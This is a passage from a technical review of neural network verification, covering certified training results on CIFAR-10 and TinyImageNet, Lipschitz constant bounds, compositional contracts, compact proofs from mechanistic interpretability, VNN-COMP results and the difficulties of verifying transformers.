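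### The best results so far

Two methods published in 2026 train a new network using a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a penalty for differences between the last hidden layers of the two networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which is closer to MTL-IBP. It keeps the IBP loss but replaces the attack loss with the distance between the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean one. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margins between scores, which an ordinary attack loss would push up without limit.

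Kaulen and colleagues tuned existing methods with an automatic search rather than proposing a new loss. They used 300 training runs per method and benchmark, and looked for the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For each method, the table gives the clean accuracy followed by the certified accuracy, in per cent, of one of their tuned networks. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. All the networks have the same seven-layer design except SortNet, an older architecture that uses no ReLUs.

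| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 / none | 91.3 / none | 48.0 / none |
| IBP, tuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| SABR, tuned | 82.0 / 64.1 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
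| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more at small ε than at large ε. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 50 per cent of test images at 2/255 and 32 per cent at 8/255. By 2026 the best ReLU networks had gained 15 points at 2/255 and less than 4 at 8/255. Most of the gain at 2/255 came by 2022, when SABR reached 62.8 per cent. At 8/255, plain IBP with good tuning is within half a point of the best ReLU result, so newer losses have added very little there. TinyImageNet results have improved more than CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, from 17.9 per cent for IBP in 2021 to 30.7 per cent for MTL-IBP in 2026.

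Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they instead held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method, though training on fewer images may explain some of the drop. Either way, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods means little.

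### Where does the lost accuracy go?

Certified networks make many more mistakes on ordinary images, and it is not obvious whether robustness or the bounds are responsible. Adversarial training can separate the two because it aims at robustness without using bounds. The next table lists clean accuracy for ordinary training, for Melis and colleagues' teachers, and for the certified networks trained from those teachers.

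| Benchmark | Ordinary | Adversarial (teacher) | Certified (AD-CERT) | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 79.2% | 2.6 points | 9.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 73.6% | 53.7% | 17.7 points | 19.9 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 40.1% | 1.2 points | 6.7 points |

By this estimate, requiring a proof accounts for about four-fifths of the loss at the small radii and about half of it at 8/255. The first drop shows that robustness alone also causes a loss, which rises steeply with ε.

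This calculation could be wrong because the teachers may be less robust than they seem. They withstand known attacks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness. De Palma ran branch and bound on the first 500 test images for a similar teacher at 2/255 and certified 1.2 per cent of them. The attacks may have missed counterexamples for some images.

Still, the attack results suggest that training for tight bounds lowers clean accuracy. At 8/255, Mao, Balauca and Vechev measured 78.7 per cent clean accuracy for a PGD-trained network and 52.7 per cent for one trained with SABR. Both withstood attacks on about 36 per cent of the test images, though nearly all of the SABR network's robustness could be proved. A better form of adversarial training raised that figure to 42 per cent with the same clean accuracy as PGD. Reducing the weight of the IBP loss also tends to restore clean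 accuracy, and Melis and colleagues found on TinyImageNet that a moderate reduction improves certified accuracy too.

Some images seem to be hard for every method. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared six certified digit classifiers at ε = 0.3 and found 452 of 10,000 test images that none of them could certify. If the six had failed independently, there would have been almost none. These images may lie too close to another class, but all six training methods use IBP somewhere, so a shared weakness of IBP could produce the same pattern.

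Interval bounds do not always reduce accuracy much. On digits at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.3 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 99.5 for ordinary training, and certifies 98.5 per cent of the images. The approximation theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev allows for similar results on harder tasks, but the networks it guarantees may be too large to be practical, or training may be unable to find them.

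At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.4 per cent of the photographs, while every ReLU network in the table stays below 36 per cent, with about the same clean accuracy. This is the clearest sign that the ceiling at this radius is not a property of the photographs. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. However, SortNet does much worse than the best ReLU networks at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so its advantage is specific to large perturbations. SortNet's guarantee comes from its architecture. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a change to the input cannot grow as it passes through the network.

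## Can blocks be certified separately and their guarantees joined?

SortNet's guarantee requires only one number per layer, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If one block has constant L1 and the next has constant L2, a change of size d becomes at most L1·d after the first block and L2·L1·d after the second, so the constants multiply. Each constant holds for every input to its block, so separate teams could certify the blocks without knowing what the other blocks do.

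### Constants that multiply

The value of the constant depends on how we measure distance. The maximum norm measures a change by its largest coordinate, and the Euclidean norm by its ordinary length. A ReLU never increases a distance in either norm, so its constant is 1, and we only need the constants of the weight matrices in the example network.

| Norm | First layer | Second layer | Product | True value |
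|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Euclidean | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 |

In the maximum norm, the first layer doubles the input change (1, 1), turning it into the hidden change (2, 0). The second layer doubles a change only when both hidden neurons move equally, as in (1, 1). The input change (1, 0) produces that hidden change, and the first layer does not stretch it. The two layers therefore never double the same change.

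In the Euclidean norm, the first layer stretches every direction by √2. It maps the input change (1, 0) to (1, 1), the direction that the second layer stretches most, so the full factor of 2 occurs wherever both neurons are active. For two affine layers, the product is exact if and only if the first layer maps some change that it stretches most to a direction that the second layer stretches most. Otherwise the product is too large, for much the same reason that boxes widen through wrapping.

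A Lipschitz constant also bounds the output. At the centre of the input square, y is 0. No input is further than 1 from the centre in the maximum norm, so the product of 4 gives y ≤ 4, the same as IBP. In the Euclidean norm, the farthest inputs are the corners, at distance √2, so the constant 2 gives y ≤ 2.83, slightly tighter than the triangle relaxation's 3.

Suppose a classifier's winning score leads every other score by at least m, and the network has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) can change the label. The factor √2 arises because the lead shrinks fastest when the winning score falls and another rises by the same amount.

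### Improving on the product

The product can also be loose in the Euclidean norm. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a true constant of 1, but its two weight matrices each have constant √2, so the product is 2. The product does not reflect that the two pre-activations always move in opposite directions.

Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If a pre-activation changes by δ, the output changes by some η between 0 and δ, so η(δ − η) is never negative. For |x|, let x change by d, so that the pre-activations change by d and −d, and let the ReLU outputs change by η1 and η2. Then

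d² − (η1 + η2)² = 2·η1(d − η1) + 2·η2(−d − η2) + (d − η1 + η2)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d, and the constant is exactly 1. For larger networks, a semidefinite program searches for the multipliers (here 2 and 2) that give the smallest provable constant. LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but less accurate.

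Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate variant with constraints on pairs of neurons, but it is not sound. It assumes that the difference between two neurons' output changes lies between zero and the difference between their pre-activation changes. If both pre-activations rise by 1 and only one neuron is active, the outputs change by 1 and 0, but the assumption requires them to change equally.

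Even the sound variants are slow on deep networks, so Fazlyab and colleagues split these networks into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. For 500 layers of 100 neurons, this took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. But multiplying the bounds loosens the result at every join between pieces, just as multiplying single-layer bounds does between layers.

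Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, avoid this by passing a matrix from layer to layer instead of a number. The matrix records how much the earlier layers can stretch changes in each direction. Starting with the identity matrix M0, the program computes

Mi = Λi − ¼·Λi·Wi·Mi−1⁻¹·Wiᵀ·Λi,

where Wi is the layer's weight matrix and Λi is a diagonal matrix of its multipliers. Every Mi must be positive definite. The square of the final constant is the largest eigenvalue of W·M⁻¹·Wᵀ, where W is the last weight matrix and M is the last matrix computed.

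LipSDP's large condition can be split into one small condition per layer without any loss. Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time then causes a small loss. ECLipsE chooses them with a small semidefinite program that takes the next layer's weights into account, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula that ignores the next layer. For |x|, ECLipsE can give a bound as close to 1 as we like, and ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 (about 1.41).

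The table shows the results for a network with random weights and 20 layers of 80 neurons.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer constants | 4.023 | not timed |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.544 | 0.05 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.531 | 125 s |
| ECLipsE | 3.078 | 28 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.077 | 303 s |

ECLipsE is almost as tight as LipSDP-Neuron and ten times faster, but its bound is only 23 per cent below the product. The gain is larger on deeper networks and smaller on wide ones. With 100 layers of 80 neurons, ECLipsE's bound was 44 per cent below the product after 157 seconds, while neither LipSDP variant finished within 15 minutes. With 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, only ECLipsE-Fast finished within half an hour. It took 16 seconds, and its bound was 9 per cent below the product. For n layers of m neurons, the amount of computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE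 and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast.

Evidence is mixed on how close these bounds are to the true constants. On digit classifiers, Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than the older CPLip method. On random networks, Xu and Sivaranjani found CPLip tighter. With 10 layers of 100 neurons, it gave a bound of 1.89, compared with 3.41 for ECLipsE, but CPLip becomes impractical for deeper networks.

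### Constants for a limited region

A Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs can be far too large for the inputs in one query. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) therefore computes constants that need to hold only in a ball around one input. It multiplies the ball's radius by the constant of the network up to a given neuron, which limits how far that neuron's pre-activation can move from its value at the centre. If the resulting interval excludes zero, the ReLU is stable and its slope is exactly 0 or 1 throughout the ball. These tighter slope bounds give smaller constants for later layers.

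On a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product was 3.07 × 10^10. The gradient at the centre of the ball had length 0.0015, and no valid constant can be smaller than that. As the ball shrank, the local constants fell to almost this value. The gain was much smaller on a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients. The perturbations certified with the local constants were, on average, 6.14 times as large as those certified with the product.

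Using a local constant makes the blocks less independent. The constant is valid only if the earlier blocks keep their outputs in the region it covers, which also has to be proved.

One can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training instead of measuring it afterwards. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) did this for language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a constant below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent required a bound of 10^264, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

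### How errors add up across blocks

Lipschitz constants also limit the damage from replacing each block with a simpler approximation. Suppose the real and simplified networks differ by at most E before a block with constant L, and the simplified block is within e of the real one. The real block stretches the existing difference to at most L·E, and the approximation adds at most e:

new difference ≤ L·E + e.

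Repeating this for n blocks gives a total error of at most

en + Ln·en−1 + Ln·Ln−1·en−2 + …,

so each block's error is multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. The limit e must hold for the values that the simplified network passes to the block, including any that never occur in the real network.

With a constant of 2 and an error of 0.01 per block, the error bound for three blocks is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. For thirty blocks, it is 0.01 × (2^30 − 1), or about ten million. The next table shows how strongly the bound depends on the constant.

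| Constant per block | Total error, 3 blocks | Total error, 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 10.7 million |
| 1.1 | 0.033 | 1.64 |
| 1.01 | 0.030 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

A residual block computes x + h(x), so its constant is at most 1 + c, where c is the constant of the inner function h. If c is 0.01, the bound for thirty blocks is only slightly larger than the sum of their errors. If c is 1, the block's constant can be 2, and the bound is as bad as in the first row. To keep the bound useful at any depth, c has to shrink as the number of blocks grows. With n blocks and c = 1/n, the product of the constants stays below 2.72 for every n.

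The formula assumes that every error points in the direction that the later blocks stretch most. Real errors often partly cancel or shrink, but a proof can use this only if it shows that they must.

### Contracts and the condition in the middle

A contract is a proved statement that inputs satisfying one condition give outputs satisfying another. If P implies Q across block one, and Q implies R across block two, then P implies R across both. This is the composition principle with Q as the intermediate set. Bound propagation computes Q forwards from P, but Q can also come from a designer, from data or from working backwards from R. Different tools can prove the two contracts.

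The strongest possible Q describes exactly the values that block one produces from P, and the weakest describes all the values that block two maps into R. Any condition between them works, but both extremes can be as complicated as the blocks themselves, so the difficulty is finding a simple condition in between.

For the query y ≤ 2 on the example network, the middle condition Q has to be a1 + a2 ≤ 2, where a1 and a2 are the hidden neurons' outputs. A Q that limits each neuron separately is too weak, because it can be no smaller than the IBP box, whose corner at (2, 2) prevents it from proving even y ≤ 3.9. A condition that links the neurons is enough here, but a layer with hundreds of neurons has very many possible links.

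Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for conditions on which neurons are active and which are inactive. They illustrate this with a classifier whose first layer computes the same a1 and a2. Its second layer computes ReLU(0.5·a2 − 0.2·a1) and ReLU(0.1·a1 − 0.5·a2), and class 1 wins if the first is larger. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0, then a1 is inactive and a2 is active. Whenever a1 is inactive and a2 is active, the second layer's outputs are 0.5·a2 and 0, so class 1 wins. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, splitting proofs at such patterns reduced the computation they needed.

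In larger networks, a program can learn these patterns from data. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that runs the network on many inputs, records the neurons at one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict whether the output has the desired property. Each path through the tree is a candidate for Q. One rule for a digit classifier held for 4,332 training images of the digit 5, made no errors on the test images, and covered 78 per cent of the relevant ones. Another rule, for the digit 2, made no errors in training but was wrong for about 5 per cent of the test images it covered, so it does not hold in general.

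A solver must therefore prove each rule before anyone can use it in a contract. Prophecy first tries the box around all the training examples that satisfy the rule. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of a single example and, if necessary, the network's inputs too. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one input, which the network is already known to classify correctly.

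### Networks as parts of larger systems

Contracts are easier to write when the values passed between components have a plain meaning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from program verification. If one component has a property whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system always satisfies A, then the whole system has the property.

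Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops in time if the network outputs "red". Ordinary verification tools can check this without analysing the network. The network's contract should be that it outputs "red" whenever the light is red, but images of red lights are hard to define mathematically. The researchers therefore group training images that lie close together and have the same label, and use a solver to check whether the network gives this label throughout a region around each group.

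They tested this part of the method on ACAS Xu, using about 2.7 million labelled inputs, and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these, the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain wrong advice. Nothing is proved outside these regions, so the car or aircraft needs a monitor that recognises such inputs and switches to a safe fallback. The system-level guarantee therefore depends on the monitor as well as the network.

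Five years later, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction. They analysed the system without the network and computed the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that would keep the system safe. This works even if the network is too large to verify, as in their case study of an autonomous aircraft with a complex vision network. But someone still has to show that the network meets the assumption, or monitor whether it does during operation.

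Recent work has made such contracts more precise without removing this difficulty. *ScenicProver* (2025) expresses assumptions and guarantees as formulas about how a system behaves over time, and it estimates the probability that a contract holds instead of requiring it to hold in every case. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) combines two kinds of tool. A network solver proves that the network meets a specification, and a theorem prover uses that specification to prove that the whole system is safe. The researchers knew of only one earlier attempt to prove such systems safe in this way.

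*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that correct contracts are not enough if the data passed between components loses the meaning the contracts rely on. For example, if a network reports distances in feet and the controller reads them as metres, both components may meet their contracts while the system fails.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the parts

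Another way to find useful intermediate conditions is to work out what each part of a network does. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's weights carry out its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on small transformers that return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and tried 102 proof strategies on each. A strategy had to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, whereas most verifiers prove robustness around one input at a time.

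Each model has one attention head, which forms a weighted average of information from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. A separate direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the model's division into parts. Because attention forms an average, the model must be correct on an input if it is correct on certain simpler inputs, which contain only the original input's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from it. Still shorter proofs bound each part separately, using knowledge of what that part does.

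| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Run only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points, because bounding the parts separately brings back the dependency problem.

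Regrouping terms recovers much of that loss. Suppose we need the minimum of (x − y) + (y + 0.1·z), where all three variables lie between 0 and 1. Minimising each bracket separately gives −1 + 0 = −1, because y is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If we first average the second bracket over z, which gives y + 0.05, and move that average into the first, the brackets become x + 0.05 and 0.1·z − 0.05. Their separate minimums add up to 0, the true minimum. Knowing which parts hardly depend on which inputs shows where such a move will help.

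Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds were tighter when their simplified description of a part was more accurate, even among proofs of the same length. For example, the table of attention scores follows a pattern that depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The main component of this table is on average about 620 times as large as the next. In models where this ratio was higher, proofs that relied on the pattern gave tighter bounds.

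The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no visible structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with a simple approximation and assuming the worst about how the leftover errors combine. This gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was useless. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the errors do not build up in this way, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest arguments about typical errors as an alternative to worst-case proofs. Such arguments would not be sound in the sense used for verifiers.

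Later researchers have extended compact proofs to other small tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition and related operations, where more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. According to the paper, the main bottleneck for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers have so far written by hand.

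Other researchers use solvers to check claims about a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program, and explicitly does not try to verify whole language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models.

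## Why do the methods fail on large models?

Verifiers have proved robustness properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but they still fail on many queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many inputs can vary, how many neurons this makes unstable, and which operations the layers perform. Large language models are hard to verify in all three respects, and it is also hard to state what a proof about them should establish.

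### What the verification competition shows

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. Researchers propose sets of queries, called benchmarks. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce an input that violates the property.

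*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks for the July 2026 edition. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck, a new tool, with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814.

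In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 regular queries. This figure overstates how well it handles large networks, because nearly a third of the queries are about networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the larger or harder benchmarks. Some of the queries differ between the two years.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
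|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Networks inside computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
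| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 96% | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

Most of the very large networks have few inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Halving every input's interval once gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for five and about 10^925 for 3,072. The lattice networks are also less complex than their size suggests, because most of their weights are zero.

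VGG-16 has many inputs, but some of its benchmark queries let only one pixel change. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons keep fixed values and need no relaxation. Other queries let all 150,528 pixel values vary, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the benchmark's queries in 2026. Ladner and colleagues do not state how much the pixel values may change, so this result does not show that such a network can be verified at the radii used for smaller classifiers.

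The vision transformers have only two or three layers. Each pixel value may change by 1/255, and the tools have 100 seconds per image. The benchmark excludes images for which an attack succeeded. It also excludes images that simple linear bounds could verify, so the tools would verify a larger share of ordinary images. Even so, the two networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the leading tool made no progress on these networks between 2025 and 2026.

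Another tool, ACT, received full marks on this benchmark in 2026 for claiming to prove all 200 queries. This result needs caution because no tool found a counterexample to any query, so a program that always answered "proved" would also get full marks. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT settled only 24.5 per cent of the queries about photographs in 100 classes, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

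### Too many unstable neurons

On image classifiers, verifiers mostly split on unstable neurons, and wider networks usually have more of them. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, measured how this affects verification on six networks he had trained for verification with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts both the images that the verifier certified and those on which it timed out, which gives the highest certified accuracy that a better verifier could reach.

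| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Out of time | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
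| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on twice as many of its images. Over all six networks, the verifier spent the equivalent of 35 days on queries it never resolved. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, and these networks are tiny by current standards.

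Instability can make a query harder even when the network's function stays the same. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing its outputs. For example, suppose a stable neuron passes on a value z between 0 and 2. The expression

ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1

always equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At z = 1, the usual upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line of slope 0 for the second give 1.5 instead of 1. On the 2026 benchmark built with this tool, bound propagation without case splitting proved 28 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 96.

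In a deep network, the bounds also get looser from layer to layer. This leaves more neurons that the verifier cannot show to be stable, so a proof usually takes more splits.

### Memory

Linear bound propagation also needs far more memory than running the network. Suppose a language model reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each by 4,096 numbers. One layer holds 4,096,000 values. If every value in a layer can depend on every value in an earlier one, a linear relation between the two layers has 4,096,000², or about 17 trillion, coefficients. Storing them at four bytes each takes 67 terabytes.

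Most of the tools in the 2026 competition ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the coefficients would take about 2,800 of these processors, or twice as many with separate lower and upper bounds. The model itself needs only 67 megabytes for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix because it applies the same matrix to each token.

| What the program stores | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
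| Linear formula for one output | 4.1 million | 16 MB |
| IBP box for one layer | 8.2 million | 33 MB |
| Formulas for one layer if only one token varies | 17 billion | 67 GB |
| Full linear relation between two layers | 17 trillion | 67 TB |

A program can save memory by computing the full relation in batches of rows instead of storing it all at once, but this doesn't reduce the amount of computation. With 1,000 rows per batch, the coefficients need 16 gigabytes, and bounding one layer takes 4,096 batches, each with its own back-substitution through the earlier layers. IBP fits easily in memory, but its bounds are usually too loose for a network that wasn't trained with them.

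This problem is smaller in convolutional networks because each neuron depends on a small patch of the image. In a transformer, attention makes each token depend on many others, so a change to one token can soon affect the whole text. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed for the full relation.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes memory as the practical limit on verification. Standard implementations of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN keep every weight matrix and coefficient table on a single processor. The two techniques in the title divide matrices among many processors and are used to train large models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt them to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. This raises the memory limit in proportion to the number of processors, but the memory needed still grows with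 the square of the text's length.

### Products and softmax

A ReLU has one input, and two straight lines enclose it well, but attention multiplies quantities that both vary. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a score q · k, where the vector q comes from one token and k from the other. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, one from each token.

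To bound a product of two numbers x and y, a program can start from their separate ranges. If x is at least lx and y is at least ly, then (x − lx)(y − ly) cannot be negative, so

x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

The upper ends of the ranges give a second lower bound in the same way. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the two bounds are

x·y ≥ −x − y − 1,
x·y ≥ x + y − 1.

These are the best linear lower bounds for independent x and y. But a token also attends to itself, and then q and k depend on the same numbers. In the simplest case, q and k are single numbers with q = k, so their product is q², which is never negative. At q = 0, however, both formulas give −1, so no combination of them can prove a lower bound above −1. A program that keeps only one of the two gets a lower bound of −3. This is the dependency problem again, in an operation that is itself nonlinear. The bounds have to allow for q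 = 1 and k = −1, which never occur together.

In a real network, a score is the sum of many such products. With 64 of them and the usual division by √64 = 8, the lower bound on the score is −8 instead of 0. The softmax then applies the exponential function, which turns a difference of 8 into a factor of about 3,000.

How a program bounds the softmax depends on how it writes the formula. With two scores s and t, the first weight is

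exp(s)/(exp(s) + exp(t)).

If both scores, s and t, lie in [−1, 1], dividing the range of the numerator by the range of the denominator gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Writing the same weight as 1/(1 + exp(t − s)) gives the exact range, from 0.12 to 0.88, because each score appears only once.

Even exact ranges for the separate weights leave out the fact that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average is always 10. A program that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, so its bounds on the average are 2.4 and 17.6. To avoid this, the program has to account for the weights' fixed sum when it bounds the average.

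*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers in a verifier called DeepT. DeepT can limit noise terms jointly as well as separately, for example by bounding the Euclidean length of a group of them. This suits queries in which the vector representing a word can move a limited distance in any direction. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

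### Normalisation and other awkward operations

Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. For a token with two values, h and 0, where h is positive, the average and standard deviation are both h/2. The first normalised value is therefore always (h − h/2)/(h/2) = 1.

If h lies between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic places both the numerator and the denominator between 0.5 and 1.5, and their ratio between 1/3 and 3. If h can be as small as 0.1, the upper bound rises to 30. If the range of h includes zero, the bound would be infinite, but real networks add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. With a typical constant, the upper bound is still about 470.

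The transformers in the vision transformer benchmark use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation uses a fixed average and standard deviation, so it is an affine map and does not itself loosen the bounds. These transformers are therefore easier to bound than ordinary ones of the same size.

The networks in the traffic sign benchmark use another difficult operation, the sign function, which returns −1 or 1. If a pre-activation can cross zero, even by a tiny amount, the output can jump by 2. Shrinking the input region does not reduce this jump unless the neuron becomes stable. The tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions found many counterexamples for these networks but did not prove any queries.

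### How large are the language models with bounds?

SafeNLP, which Marco Casadio and colleagues proposed, is the only one of the competition's text benchmarks with published details. It has two classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises questions that call for medical advice. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence to a vector. The tools verify the classifier, which receives only 30 numbers and has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, but they don't verify the language model.

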